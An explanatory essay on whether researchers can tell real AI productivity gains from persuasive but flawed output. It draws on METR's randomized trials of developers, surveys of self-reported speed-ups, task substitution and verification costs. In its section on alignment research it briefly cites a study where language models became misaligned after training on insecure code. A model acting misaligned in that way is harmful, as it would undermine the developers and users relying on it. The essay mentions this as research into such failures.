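# Can researchers tell real AI uplift from persuasive but flawed output?

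## What counts as real uplift, and how can a flawed result look like it?

Uplift is the change in what a person or team achieves because they have an AI system, compared with having none or an older one. People who use chatbots and coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer) often report large gains, and some AI companies survey their own staff to estimate them. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 specialists who run uplift studies, notes that such studies increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating AI. Those decisions can go wrong if the gains are partly imaginary. People can misjudge how much faster they work, and they can count work as finished when it contains a mistake that nobody has noticed.

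Organisations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways, some of which appear in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). RAND, a research institute, counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK government's AI Safety Institute has used the term for the help that AI could give to people who want to do harm, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another. The word also implies a benefit, but a tool's effect can be zero or negative, which is why Paskov and colleagues call the label "human uplift study" a misnomer. RAND's broad definition works best for questions about productivity, as long as it also allows negative values.

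### The comparison nobody can observe

The difficulty of measuring uplift is older than AI. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set it out in general terms. Take a unit u, which may be a person, a task or a project. Let Y_t(u) be the outcome with the treatment (access to AI, say) and Y_c(u) the outcome under the control condition (no AI, or an older system). The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between them:

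Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Only one of the two outcomes, with AI or without it, ever happens. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, and gave the example of a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course and so cannot spend the same year on the standard one. Similarly, if a programmer fixes a bug with AI, fixing it again without AI would not show how they would have done without it the first time, because they already know the answer.

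When a user says that AI saved four hours, they are comparing the time they remember spending with a guess at how long the work would have taken without AI. Self-reported uplift, the gain that users say they get from AI, always contains such a guess, whether they offer it as a forecast or in hindsight. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, put several versions of the question to 349 technical workers. One version asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked what fraction of that value they would have delivered without AI. METR designed the two answers to be roughly reciprocal, so that someone who would have needed twice the time should have reported half the value. The answers still differed noticeably, so people evidently find this calculation hard. METR still considers surveys worth running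 because they are cheap and can address some questions that experiments cannot.

Holland's statistical solution is to estimate the average effect of a treatment instead of its effect in a single case. Some units get the treatment and others the control, and researchers compare the average outcomes of the two groups. The difference estimates the average effect as long as the groups were alike to begin with, but often they are not. People who choose to use AI may be keener than those who avoid it, and they may save it for the tasks where it does well. A distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out is called a selection effect.

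Measured uplift is the gain that appears when researchers compare work under different conditions, ideally assigned at random. A randomized controlled trial guards against differences between groups by letting chance decide which people or tasks get the treatment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had programmers list their tasks, then used a simulated coin flip to decide which ones they could use AI for. The programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed they worked faster.

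Trials also have limits. They measure uplift only relative to what the control group had. One specialist Paskov and colleagues interviewed noted that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a study of Copilot measures the step from one tool to the next. Participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations of it can change how they work. Some of the control group may secretly use AI, or the developer may update the model partway through the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or verbosity. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't fix a scoring method that can give high scores to fluent wrong answers.

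### Less effort, less time, more value

A person who works with AI may notice that the work feels easier, takes less time, or produces more of value. These effects are easy to confuse.

People probably notice ease first. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), AI assistance lowered mental effort on 17 of 24 simple tasks, and the average score on a standard workload questionnaire fell from 2.35 to 1.76. Yet five of the 24 tasks took longer with AI, including naming the colour made by mixing white and black. The five slower tasks may not be among the 17 easier ones, so these counts alone don't prove that anyone mistook ease for speed. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) gives a reason to expect that mistake. A task can take a long time and still feel effortless, and people may mistake the saved effort for saved time.

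The feeling of ease may not even be a good guide to effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants who read program code with AI help had a higher measured workload than those who read without it, at every level of experience. When the researchers then quizzed participants without the tool, those who had relied on it had to work harder, probably because it had let them skip the step-by-step reasoning needed to understand a program. The researchers leave open whether the help would be worth the extra effort on more complex tasks.

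AI can also save a lot of time without adding much value. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but matters little to the project.

False acceptance means judging flawed work to be sound. A user who does this may really have saved time and effort, and the resulting program or report appears to be worth as much as a correct one. Producing it can feel the same as real uplift. Only the result differs, so telling the two apart depends heavily on how easily somebody can check the result.

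### From easy to hard to verify

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes research tasks as ranging from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria and experts reliably agree on the answers, while fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can recognise a bus in a picture, though few people could specify exactly what makes the picture show one. Problems arise with tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. A related, slightly broader category is hard-to-verify tasks, which have no easy, reliable test of whether the result is right.

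A program that comes with tests is relatively easy to check. The tests may run in seconds, and they show whether the program does what they cover, though they can miss other flaws. Some mathematical results are just as easy to check, however hard they were to find. In July 2026, mathematicians announced a counterexample, found with the AI model Fable, to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps have inverses. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao could confirm it "by a brief calculation".

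An experiment that needs interpretation is harder to judge. The measurements may be sound and the conclusion still wrong, so a reviewer has to ask whether another explanation fits the data and what a further experiment ought to show. Even a conclusion that experts agree on can be wrong. Physicists of the 19th century widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues use the episode to show how poor the judgement of a whole field can be. It also shows that more contact with the evidence corrects such errors.

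Philosophical arguments mostly lack that kind of correction. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work that people must evaluate mainly by thinking and arguing about it, without getting to see the answer afterwards. He defines it by how the work can be checked, not by the skill it requires. Relativity was a giant conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside his definition because physicists could test it with predictions and mathematics. He thinks humanity's record of judging conceptual research is fairly weak, because disagreement in philosophy, politics and futurism is so widespread and persistent.

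These differences affect how long a flawed result stays accepted. A failing test can expose a bad program within minutes. A wrong reading of an experiment may stand until somebody runs a better one, and a bad argument in philosophy can persuade people indefinitely.

### What alignment research is

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Its parts fall at very different points on the range. Some of the work can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, though the researchers caution that the results may not carry over to open-ended work. A larger share resembles ordinary experimental science. Carlsmith's example is a study in which language models became notably misaligned after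 training on insecure program code, a finding that other researchers can probe with further experiments. The conceptual parts include describing how an AI system might become dangerous, clarifying what it means to be an agent, and proposing ways to supervise systems that do not exist yet.

Even the experimental parts usually end in a judgement that no experiment settles. Bowkis and colleagues explain that developers cannot safely put a very capable AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or deliberately flawed smaller models, and then decide how much those reveal about the system they care about. Researchers disagree about how much purely conceptual work the field needs. Carlsmith has met some who think it is basically the only kind that matters and others who think it is basically irrelevant. He thinks the full path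 to safe superintelligence will require some, but that a good deal of automation could come first without major advances in such untestable work.

### What an undetected flaw costs

A made-up example shows how a gain in speed can vanish. Suppose that a task takes 10 hours unaided and 6 hours with AI. On those figures AI makes the work 1.67 times faster. Now suppose that a flaw which slips past the person doing the task costs 20 hours later on, for tracing the fault, redoing the work and repairing whatever other people built on top of it. Call the time spent on the task T, the probability that a flaw slips through p, and the later cost of such a flaw L. Then:

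average total cost = T + p × L

If flaws slip through 5% of the time unaided and 25% of the time with AI, the two routes come out equal.

| | Time spent (T) | Chance of an undetected flaw (p) | Later cost of a flaw (L) | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 10 hours | 5% | 20 hours | 10 + 1 = 11 hours |
| With AI | 6 hours | 25% | 20 hours | 6 + 5 = 11 hours |

The gain is zero. AI breaks even when the extra probability of a flaw, multiplied by the hours lost to a flaw (L), equals the hours AI saves, and here 0.20 × 20 is 4. If L were only 5 hours, the averages would be 10.25 hours unaided and 7.25 with AI, a real gain of about 1.4 times. If L were 40 hours, the averages would be 12 and 16, and the person would do better without AI.

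The user can see very little of this while working. A user who keeps a record can see the 6 hours, but the 10 hours are an estimate of something that did not happen. No single task reveals the probability p, because a user who knew about the flaw would have fixed it. Estimating p requires rechecking many finished tasks with a better check than the one they first passed. The loss L comes later, perhaps to a colleague, and may go untraced to the task that caused it.

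Most of the user's experience will also be favourable, so a person who remembers the typical task will remember a success. Out of 100 tasks done with AI under these assumptions, 75 take 6 hours each, which is faster than working unaided, and cause no further trouble. The other 25 take 26 hours each including repairs, which cancels out all the time saved on the first 75.

A trial can miss the loss too. If researchers stop the clock when the participant hands in the work, they will record 6 hours against 10 and report a large uplift. Becker and colleagues partly avoided this by including the time programmers spent on changes after another developer had reviewed their code, but the time needed to fix a flaw that the reviewer also missed would still not be counted.

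Checking adds to the visible hours in the formula to reduce the hidden ones. Suppose two extra hours of review lower the chance of an undetected flaw with AI from 25% to 10%. The average total becomes 8 + 2 = 10 hours, one hour less than working unaided, even though the task looks slower than it did without the review. This helps only if the review catches flaws. In conceptual work, the same argument may persuade the reviewer too, and then the extra two hours raise T without lowering p.

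## How far did developers misjudge their own speed?

The hours a task takes are much easier to record than the chance of a hidden flaw or its later consequences, but people can still misjudge how AI changes those hours. The best-known evidence is a trial Becker and colleagues ran for METR with the coding tools of February to June 2025.

### The trial of early-2025 tools

The 16 developers contributed regularly to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The researchers asked each developer to list real work they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, split where possible into tasks of two hours or less.

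For every task, the developer estimated how long it would take with AI and without it. Random assignment then determined whether they could use AI. Some earlier field experiments had measured output by counting lines of code or changes submitted, but a developer with AI may write wordier code or split one change into several without getting more done. In this trial, the tasks were listed before assignment, so neither habit could inflate the result.

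On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

On average, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer).

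Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate. The researchers described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine learning specialists 38%. None of the machine learning specialists predicted a slowdown.

A simple comparison of averages would have made the slowdown look larger, at 34%. By chance, the tasks in the AI group were a little harder: developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the other group. The researchers allowed for this with a regression, which in effect compares tasks of similar expected difficulty:

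log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The constants α and δ describe how forecasts relate to actual times, and ε is the variation that the forecast doesn't capture. The effect of AI is β, which e^β − 1 converts to a percentage, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.174. Other ways of estimating the effect gave similar results.

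The developers timed themselves, counting only active work. Because self-reported times can be unreliable, the researchers checked them against screen recordings. On the same set of tasks, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own figures. The developers evidently knew how long they had worked but misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. They also could not easily have seen the slowdown in their own logs, because each developer had only about 15 tasks, of very different sizes.

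### Which explanations held up

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found some support for five. The developers knew their projects very well, which left AI less to add. The projects were large and complex, and depended on unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output. Because the developers were too optimistic about AI, they may have kept using it where it didn't help.

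Participants' accounts are consistent with this. One developer said he wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing the work himself. Another was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a change) for the first time, and thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. The slowdown was also larger on the kinds of task that developers already knew well.

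The researchers found evidence against six other explanations. Developers who used similar editors for both kinds of task also slowed down, so the slowdown wasn't simply due to an unfamiliar editor. Cheating was rare, with AI appearing in only 3 of 54 labelled recordings of tasks that forbade it. The models were mostly among the best available at the time. Unfinished tasks, the measure of time and the statistical method didn't account for the result either.

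That left nine explanations undecided. Some developers reported that being in an experiment had led them to overuse AI. Developers may also have done more work on each task when AI was available. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, though a difference of that size could easily be chance. Practice may matter as well. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience got faster, but one person's result isn't enough to show that experience was the cause. Becker and colleagues call the whole analysis speculative, because 246 tasks are too few to test 20 explanations properly.

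Later accounts sometimes explain the slowdown with more certainty. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) attributes it to the time developers spent reviewing, debugging and integrating the AI's code. The recordings are consistent with this. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reading its output. They also spent somewhat more time idle. But this breakdown doesn't prove which activity caused the slowdown.

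None of the 20 explanations accounts for the false impression of speed. In IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead researchers, says their work does not fully address why the gap exists. AI may have made the work feel easier. One participant said tasks felt like less effort with AI, but another noticed no difference.

### Separating the slowdown from the misjudgement

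The trial supports the claims that AI slowed these developers down and that they misjudged its effect. People often merge these claims, but a better tool could eliminate the slowdown without improving anyone's ability to judge their own speed.

The evidence that developers misjudged their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the measured effect starts at 2% longer, so the slowdown could have been slight. But even if AI had made no difference, developers who remembered a 20% saving would have been wrong by 20 percentage points. A true saving of 20% would lie far outside the interval.

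However, the hindsight estimate rests on a single exit-survey question, which asked each developer how many times faster or slower AI had made them across all their tasks. An answer of 1.25 meant a 20% cut in time. Only 16 people answered, so a few careless replies could shift the average. Some developers may also have considered more than time, giving AI credit for extra tests or tidier code. The forecasts, which were even more optimistic, are more reliable because developers made a separate one for each task.

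Developers overestimated how much time AI would save overall, but they were roughly right about which tasks it would help most. The correlation between forecast and actual task times was 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. On tasks where they had forecast a saving of at least a third, AI did not slow them down, and the smaller the forecast saving, the larger the slowdown. A team could therefore use such forecasts to decide which tasks to give to AI, even if it didn't trust them to estimate the hours saved.

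The slowdown itself is harder to generalise. By the researchers' estimates, AI slowed down 75% of the participants. The main regression treats the 246 tasks as separate observations, although only 16 people did them. That is suitable for estimating how AI affected these people on these projects, but it gives much less information about other developers. The confidence interval does not account for how results might change with a different group or a different kind of software. Becker and colleagues thought AI might bring large gains on small new projects or in work on unfamiliar code.

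In *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture that the gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code. This would explain why trials on small exercises have found large time savings. But the older trials also used different tools and different people, and Michels and colleagues point out that no study they reviewed was designed to test the conjecture.

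### The follow-up with late-2025 tools

METR started a new experiment in August 2025, when many developers were already using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In it, 57 developers, including 10 from the original trial, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. As before, METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

In the results METR (2026) published in February, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR writes the larger effect as a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. Michels and colleagues describe the original group's result as essentially unchanged, although it had moved from 19% more time to 18% less.

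METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much larger. The main problem is a selection effect. More developers than before declined to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by declining.

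Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 60% on the other five. The average saving is 35%. If the developer doesn't submit three of the tasks with the 60% saving, the average over the remaining seven falls to about 24%. Random assignment can't correct this because it only divides the tasks that developers submit.

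The argument assumes that developers can tell in advance which tasks AI will speed up most. The first trial suggests they can, at least roughly, and the new data show a similar pattern. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated an overall speed-up of 6% across both groups. The estimate was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying others, partly because it gave a larger difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty. The result therefore supports METR's reasoning only weakly.

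TFD also found that the effect varied a good deal between developers, with an estimated speed-up of 25% for the one who gained most. To gauge the possible effect of missing data, TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the top of the observed range. That gave an overall speed-up of about 20%. The calculation is rough, and TFD does not offer it as a best guess. It also can't rule out much larger gains on tasks that nobody submitted.

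Timing tasks had also become harder. A developer who starts an agent on one task may work on something else until it finishes. If they count the waiting time, AI looks slower than it was. Otherwise, they have to remember how many minutes they spent on each of several overlapping jobs. Several participants told METR this was difficult. Some also said that AI had changed which tasks they took on, or how good the finished work was, so even accurate times would leave out part of the effect.

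METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems likely, since both new estimates point towards a saving and the known selection effects probably hide part of it. But METR's judgement also rests on conversations with participants, and the first trial gave good reason to doubt participants' sense of their own speed. A refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that AI is faster, either. After the 2025 trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, even though AI had slowed most of them down. They may have liked it for other reasons, such as ease.

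### Whether other people make the same mistake

A stronger case for a general misjudgement needs other studies that recorded both what people believed and what a clock or computer log showed, and such studies are scarce. Surveys are more common, but their wording can hide a slowdown. If a survey asks people whether they agree that AI makes them more productive, someone whom AI slows down can only disagree, which is also the answer for someone it doesn't affect. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, finds mostly positive effects but warns against treating perceived gains and observed performance as interchangeable.

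The comparisons below come from Becker and colleagues, two studies that Lobentanzer reviews, *The efficiency-gain illusion*, and *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot study of doctors.

| People and work | What they believed | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers on their own projects | 20% less time, in hindsight | 19% more time |
| Developers on one set exercise with Copilot | A gain of about 35% | 56% faster |
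| Members of the public on 24 simple tasks | 55.7 seconds saved, as a forecast | 7.5 seconds saved |
| 252 doctors with AI note-taking | 86.5% thought that their documentation time had fallen | No link between a doctor's belief and the change in their time |
| Doctors in a pilot of AI note-taking | Mostly hours saved per week | 13.6 minutes saved per day |

Developers in the Copilot trial, unlike those in the other studies, underestimated how much AI had helped them. GitHub's own researchers ran that trial, which asked developers to build a basic web server in JavaScript. People therefore don't always exaggerate AI's help, so subtracting a standard amount from a self-report won't correct it. In both programming trials, the average guess was a gain of between 20% and 35%, but developers actually finished 56% faster in the Copilot trial and were slowed by 19% in the other. People may be giving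 a plausible-sounding figure that has little to do with what happened to them, though two trials are too few to establish that.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* shows more precisely where a forecast can go wrong. One group forecast how long tasks would take and another did them, so the study compares averages and can't show how far any one person was wrong. The forecast for working without AI was close, at 99 seconds against an actual 93.7. With AI, the forecast was 43.3 seconds, but each task took 86.2 on average. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds on average, more than the forecast for the whole task. The tasks were also very short, and a minute spent on a prompt can cancel the time saved on a sum or a spelling check but hardly matters in a two-hour job.

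Experience with AI did not correct the error. In a further experiment, the same researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or on their own, then let them choose whether to use AI for some easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started without it. They were also more convinced that AI would be faster. The experiment lasted only a single session, but it suggests that using AI doesn't by itself teach people how much time it saves. The developers in METR's trial had weeks of experience with AI on their own projects, and their estimates of the time it saved fell only from 24% to 20%.

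In medicine, AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. Lobentanzer reports that the 252 doctors studied were broadly right that the tool could save time. Documentation took about 30 seconds less per scheduled hour for every additional 10 percentage points of use. Yet doctors who felt they were saving time were no more likely than the others to have saved any. The misjudgment in METR's trial was different, because forecasts there did help to identify the tasks on which AI did better.

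In the pilot study, the logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, whereas most doctors reported saving hours. Part of the gap may arise because the survey asked all the participants about time spent on records outside clinic hours, while the logs covered only note-writing by the heaviest users. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, another study of a scribe, found that doctors spent less time on notes according to both their own perceptions and the logs. Doctors can therefore be right that they are saving time, although agreement on the direction is weaker evidence than agreement on the amount would be.

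AI doesn't seem to spoil every kind of self-assessment either. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) had students program with and without AI, scored the results, and asked the students to rate six aspects of their workload. They found that AI changed the relationship between rating and score only for physical demand. However, they studied how well the students did, and didn't ask them how much time AI had saved.

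Recent trials often don't measure how far people misjudge their own speed. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested a tool made by their employer, the design software company Figma, on 50 designers and 50 product managers. Among participants who finished the tasks, those with AI took about 20% less time, although the saving for designers was not statistically significant overall. Participants with AI also rated the tasks as easier. The researchers did not ask how much time people thought they had saved, so the trial can't show whether the designers overestimated their savings.

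METR's follow-up also doesn't establish whether professional developers who use newer agents still overestimate their speed, or by how much. Some of its developers reported very high speed-ups, but METR gives no average of their estimates to compare with the measured 18% and 4%. Even with an average, the missing tasks would have made the comparison unreliable, because a developer who remembers all their work would be judging a different set of tasks from the one METR timed.

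## Why can work get faster without gaining as much in value?

The developers in the 2025 trial had listed their tasks in advance, so they could not swap one kind of work for another. Outside an experiment, people choose what to do knowing that AI is available. They do more of the tasks it speeds up, including some that were not worth doing before, a shift called task substitution. METR's May 2026 post *Task Substitution and Uplift* explains how this shift can make the value gained differ from the time saved, even for people who know exactly how much time they saved.

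### Three measures of one working day

METR gives the example of a software engineer who divides an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which a colleague reviews). Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so they finish eight pull requests instead of four.

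| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 1.50 |

Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster AI makes the work the engineer used to do, here 1.33. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the engineer's current work would have taken without AI, here 1.5. Both are forms of speed uplift.

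Uplift in value is how many times more valuable the whole day's work has become. METR supposes that the day's value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so an engineer needs some of both. The day's value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the general version. Let t⁰ and t¹ be the time each task takes before and after AI, and x⁰ and x¹ the number of times the person does it. Adding up over all tasks:

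uplift on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰

uplift on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹

They prove that, under certain assumptions, uplift in value lies between the two. The proof relies on what people choose. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix and used the two spare hours to do a third more of everything. The engineer chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so this new mix must be worth at least as much, which means value rose by at least a third.

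Uplift on new tasks, by contrast, gives the upper limit because it compares the present with a less valuable day than the engineer actually had before AI. Without AI, an engineer who kept to the new mix would have finished about 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests in a day, worth 3.77. The present day is worth 1.5 times as much. But pull requests took longer before AI, so the engineer chose to do four of each, worth 4.

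Economists faced the same problem when measuring the cost of living, and METR traces the inequality to work by Konüs in 1924. Pricing today's shopping at old prices exaggerates how much better off people are, because at the old prices they would have bought different things.

The three measures of uplift differ more as AI's effect on one task grows. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, while a document still takes one hour, uplift is 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks.

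The proof assumes that people divide their time to get the most value, that they know how much AI speeds up each task, and that doubling every output doubles the value. Real workers may use AI partly to learn how it works, or because they wrongly believe it is faster. METR accepts that such behaviour could reverse the inequality, so it can be expected when people make well-informed choices, but it does not hold for everyone.

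### Tasks that were not worth doing before

The gap between time saved and value gained is largest for work that nobody would have attempted without AI, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once a new model could produce a working app at the first attempt. Months of work had shrunk to minutes, which can feel like an enormous gain. But earlier tools had already reduced the work involved, and he still hadn't thought the apps worth building, so their value was evidently low compared with the work they once required. Uplift on new tasks like these can overstate the gain in value by any factor.

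A few hours of such work can account for most of a week's speed uplift. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI does nothing for the other nine-tenths, the week's speed uplift is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. But if the website is worth about as much as the work it displaced, the value of the week's work is about the same as it would have been without AI.

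In a July 2026 analysis, METR considered the possibility that AI makes people over 20 times faster at writing low-stakes code that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. At 20 times the speed, an hour of this work produces what used to take 20 hours, but that output is worth only one to four hours of normal coding.

Estimates based on usage logs can also overstate the gain in value. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. METR objects that the time savings come from requests people now make to Claude, while the weights describe broad groups of tasks as they were before AI. A translator's work before AI may have included few paragraphs like the ones people now paste into a chatbot.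 If people have moved towards the easiest requests within each group, a fivefold speed-up on those requests could produce almost no gain in value.

Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times more productive while national productivity grows modestly. This is a conjecture, and the same pattern could arise if workers misjudge how much faster they work.

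### Three times faster, up to twice as valuable

METR's survey of technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026, covered both speed and value. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but had used coding agents for seven months.

METR asked respondents one question about speed, meaning the change in how long tasks take, and three about value, which it defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Two of the value questions were about months of work and the fraction of value. For the third, METR asked respondents to imagine that their team had to replace them with people who had the same skills and knowledge but no AI, and then asked "how many copies of you would it need to hire?"

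The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For one of the value questions, METR also asked about other years. The median rose from 1.3 times for March 2025 to 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

Task substitution predicts a gap in this direction, and METR had expected a wider one. The example with the five-hour pull requests shows that a person could correctly report a threefold gain in speed but only a 2.24-fold gain in value. But METR could not check either answer against a record of the work. Respondents may also have been more cautious about value because it is harder to estimate.

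The sample was far from representative. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed replied, and people who finish a long survey about AI may have unusual views on it. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. It also removed ten people whose answers had too many inconsistencies, and the median for speed was sensitive to how strictly it applied that filter.

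METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew how much developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed, and adjusted their answers to be more accurate. They may instead have adjusted too far, or had less opportunity to switch to tasks where AI helps most.

METR also examined the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. It found public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others made claims about AI agents that METR found hard to believe. A fifth person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this showed a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. These seven extreme answers are weak evidence about the typical respondent,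 but they show that people can exaggerate even when a question about value is carefully worded.

As another check, METR asked how much people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median answer was 29% of a month's salary. METR considers this weak evidence of a large benefit. It had used an AI model to estimate the salaries, and some respondents offered more than their estimated salary. An employee's willingness to pay is also a poor measure of value that goes mainly to the employer.

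### What scientists do with the time

Scientists report large time savings too. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google's study *AI in Science*. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research. If a scientist who works 40 hours would have needed 47 without AI, the speed uplift is about 1.2.

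"Hours saved" is ambiguous in the same way as a speed ratio. METR's engineer could truthfully report saving two hours a day based on the old tasks, or four hours based on the new ones.

The value of the saved time also depends on whether the next stage of research can use the extra output. Scientists in the Google study reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, substantial time spent verifying AI output, and a shift towards safer questions. AI had sped up some computational work, but physical experiments and validation still took time. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, explains in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that the tasks AI is not yet good at still hold discovery back. A longer list of hypotheses has some value if it lets a laboratory pick better ones to test, but otherwise the extra hypotheses add nothing until somebody tests them.

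OpenAI's study reports a larger gain. Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, and the company surveyed 251 of them. The respondents estimated that the same work at the same quality would have taken nearly twice as long without AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time*, 2026). A Chinese news report on the study gives estimates of nearly three times as long for coding and twice as long for developing ideas (许, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 2026).

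If "nearly twice as long" applied to a full 40-hour week, the same work would take almost 40 extra hours without AI, far more than the seven in Google's survey. The surveys had different participants and wording, and OpenAI's participants had chosen to join a programme that gave them AI tools. Holding quality constant stops people from comparing careful work with careless work, but it does not rule out task substitution, because the estimate still starts from work the scientists did with AI, some of which they might not have done without it.

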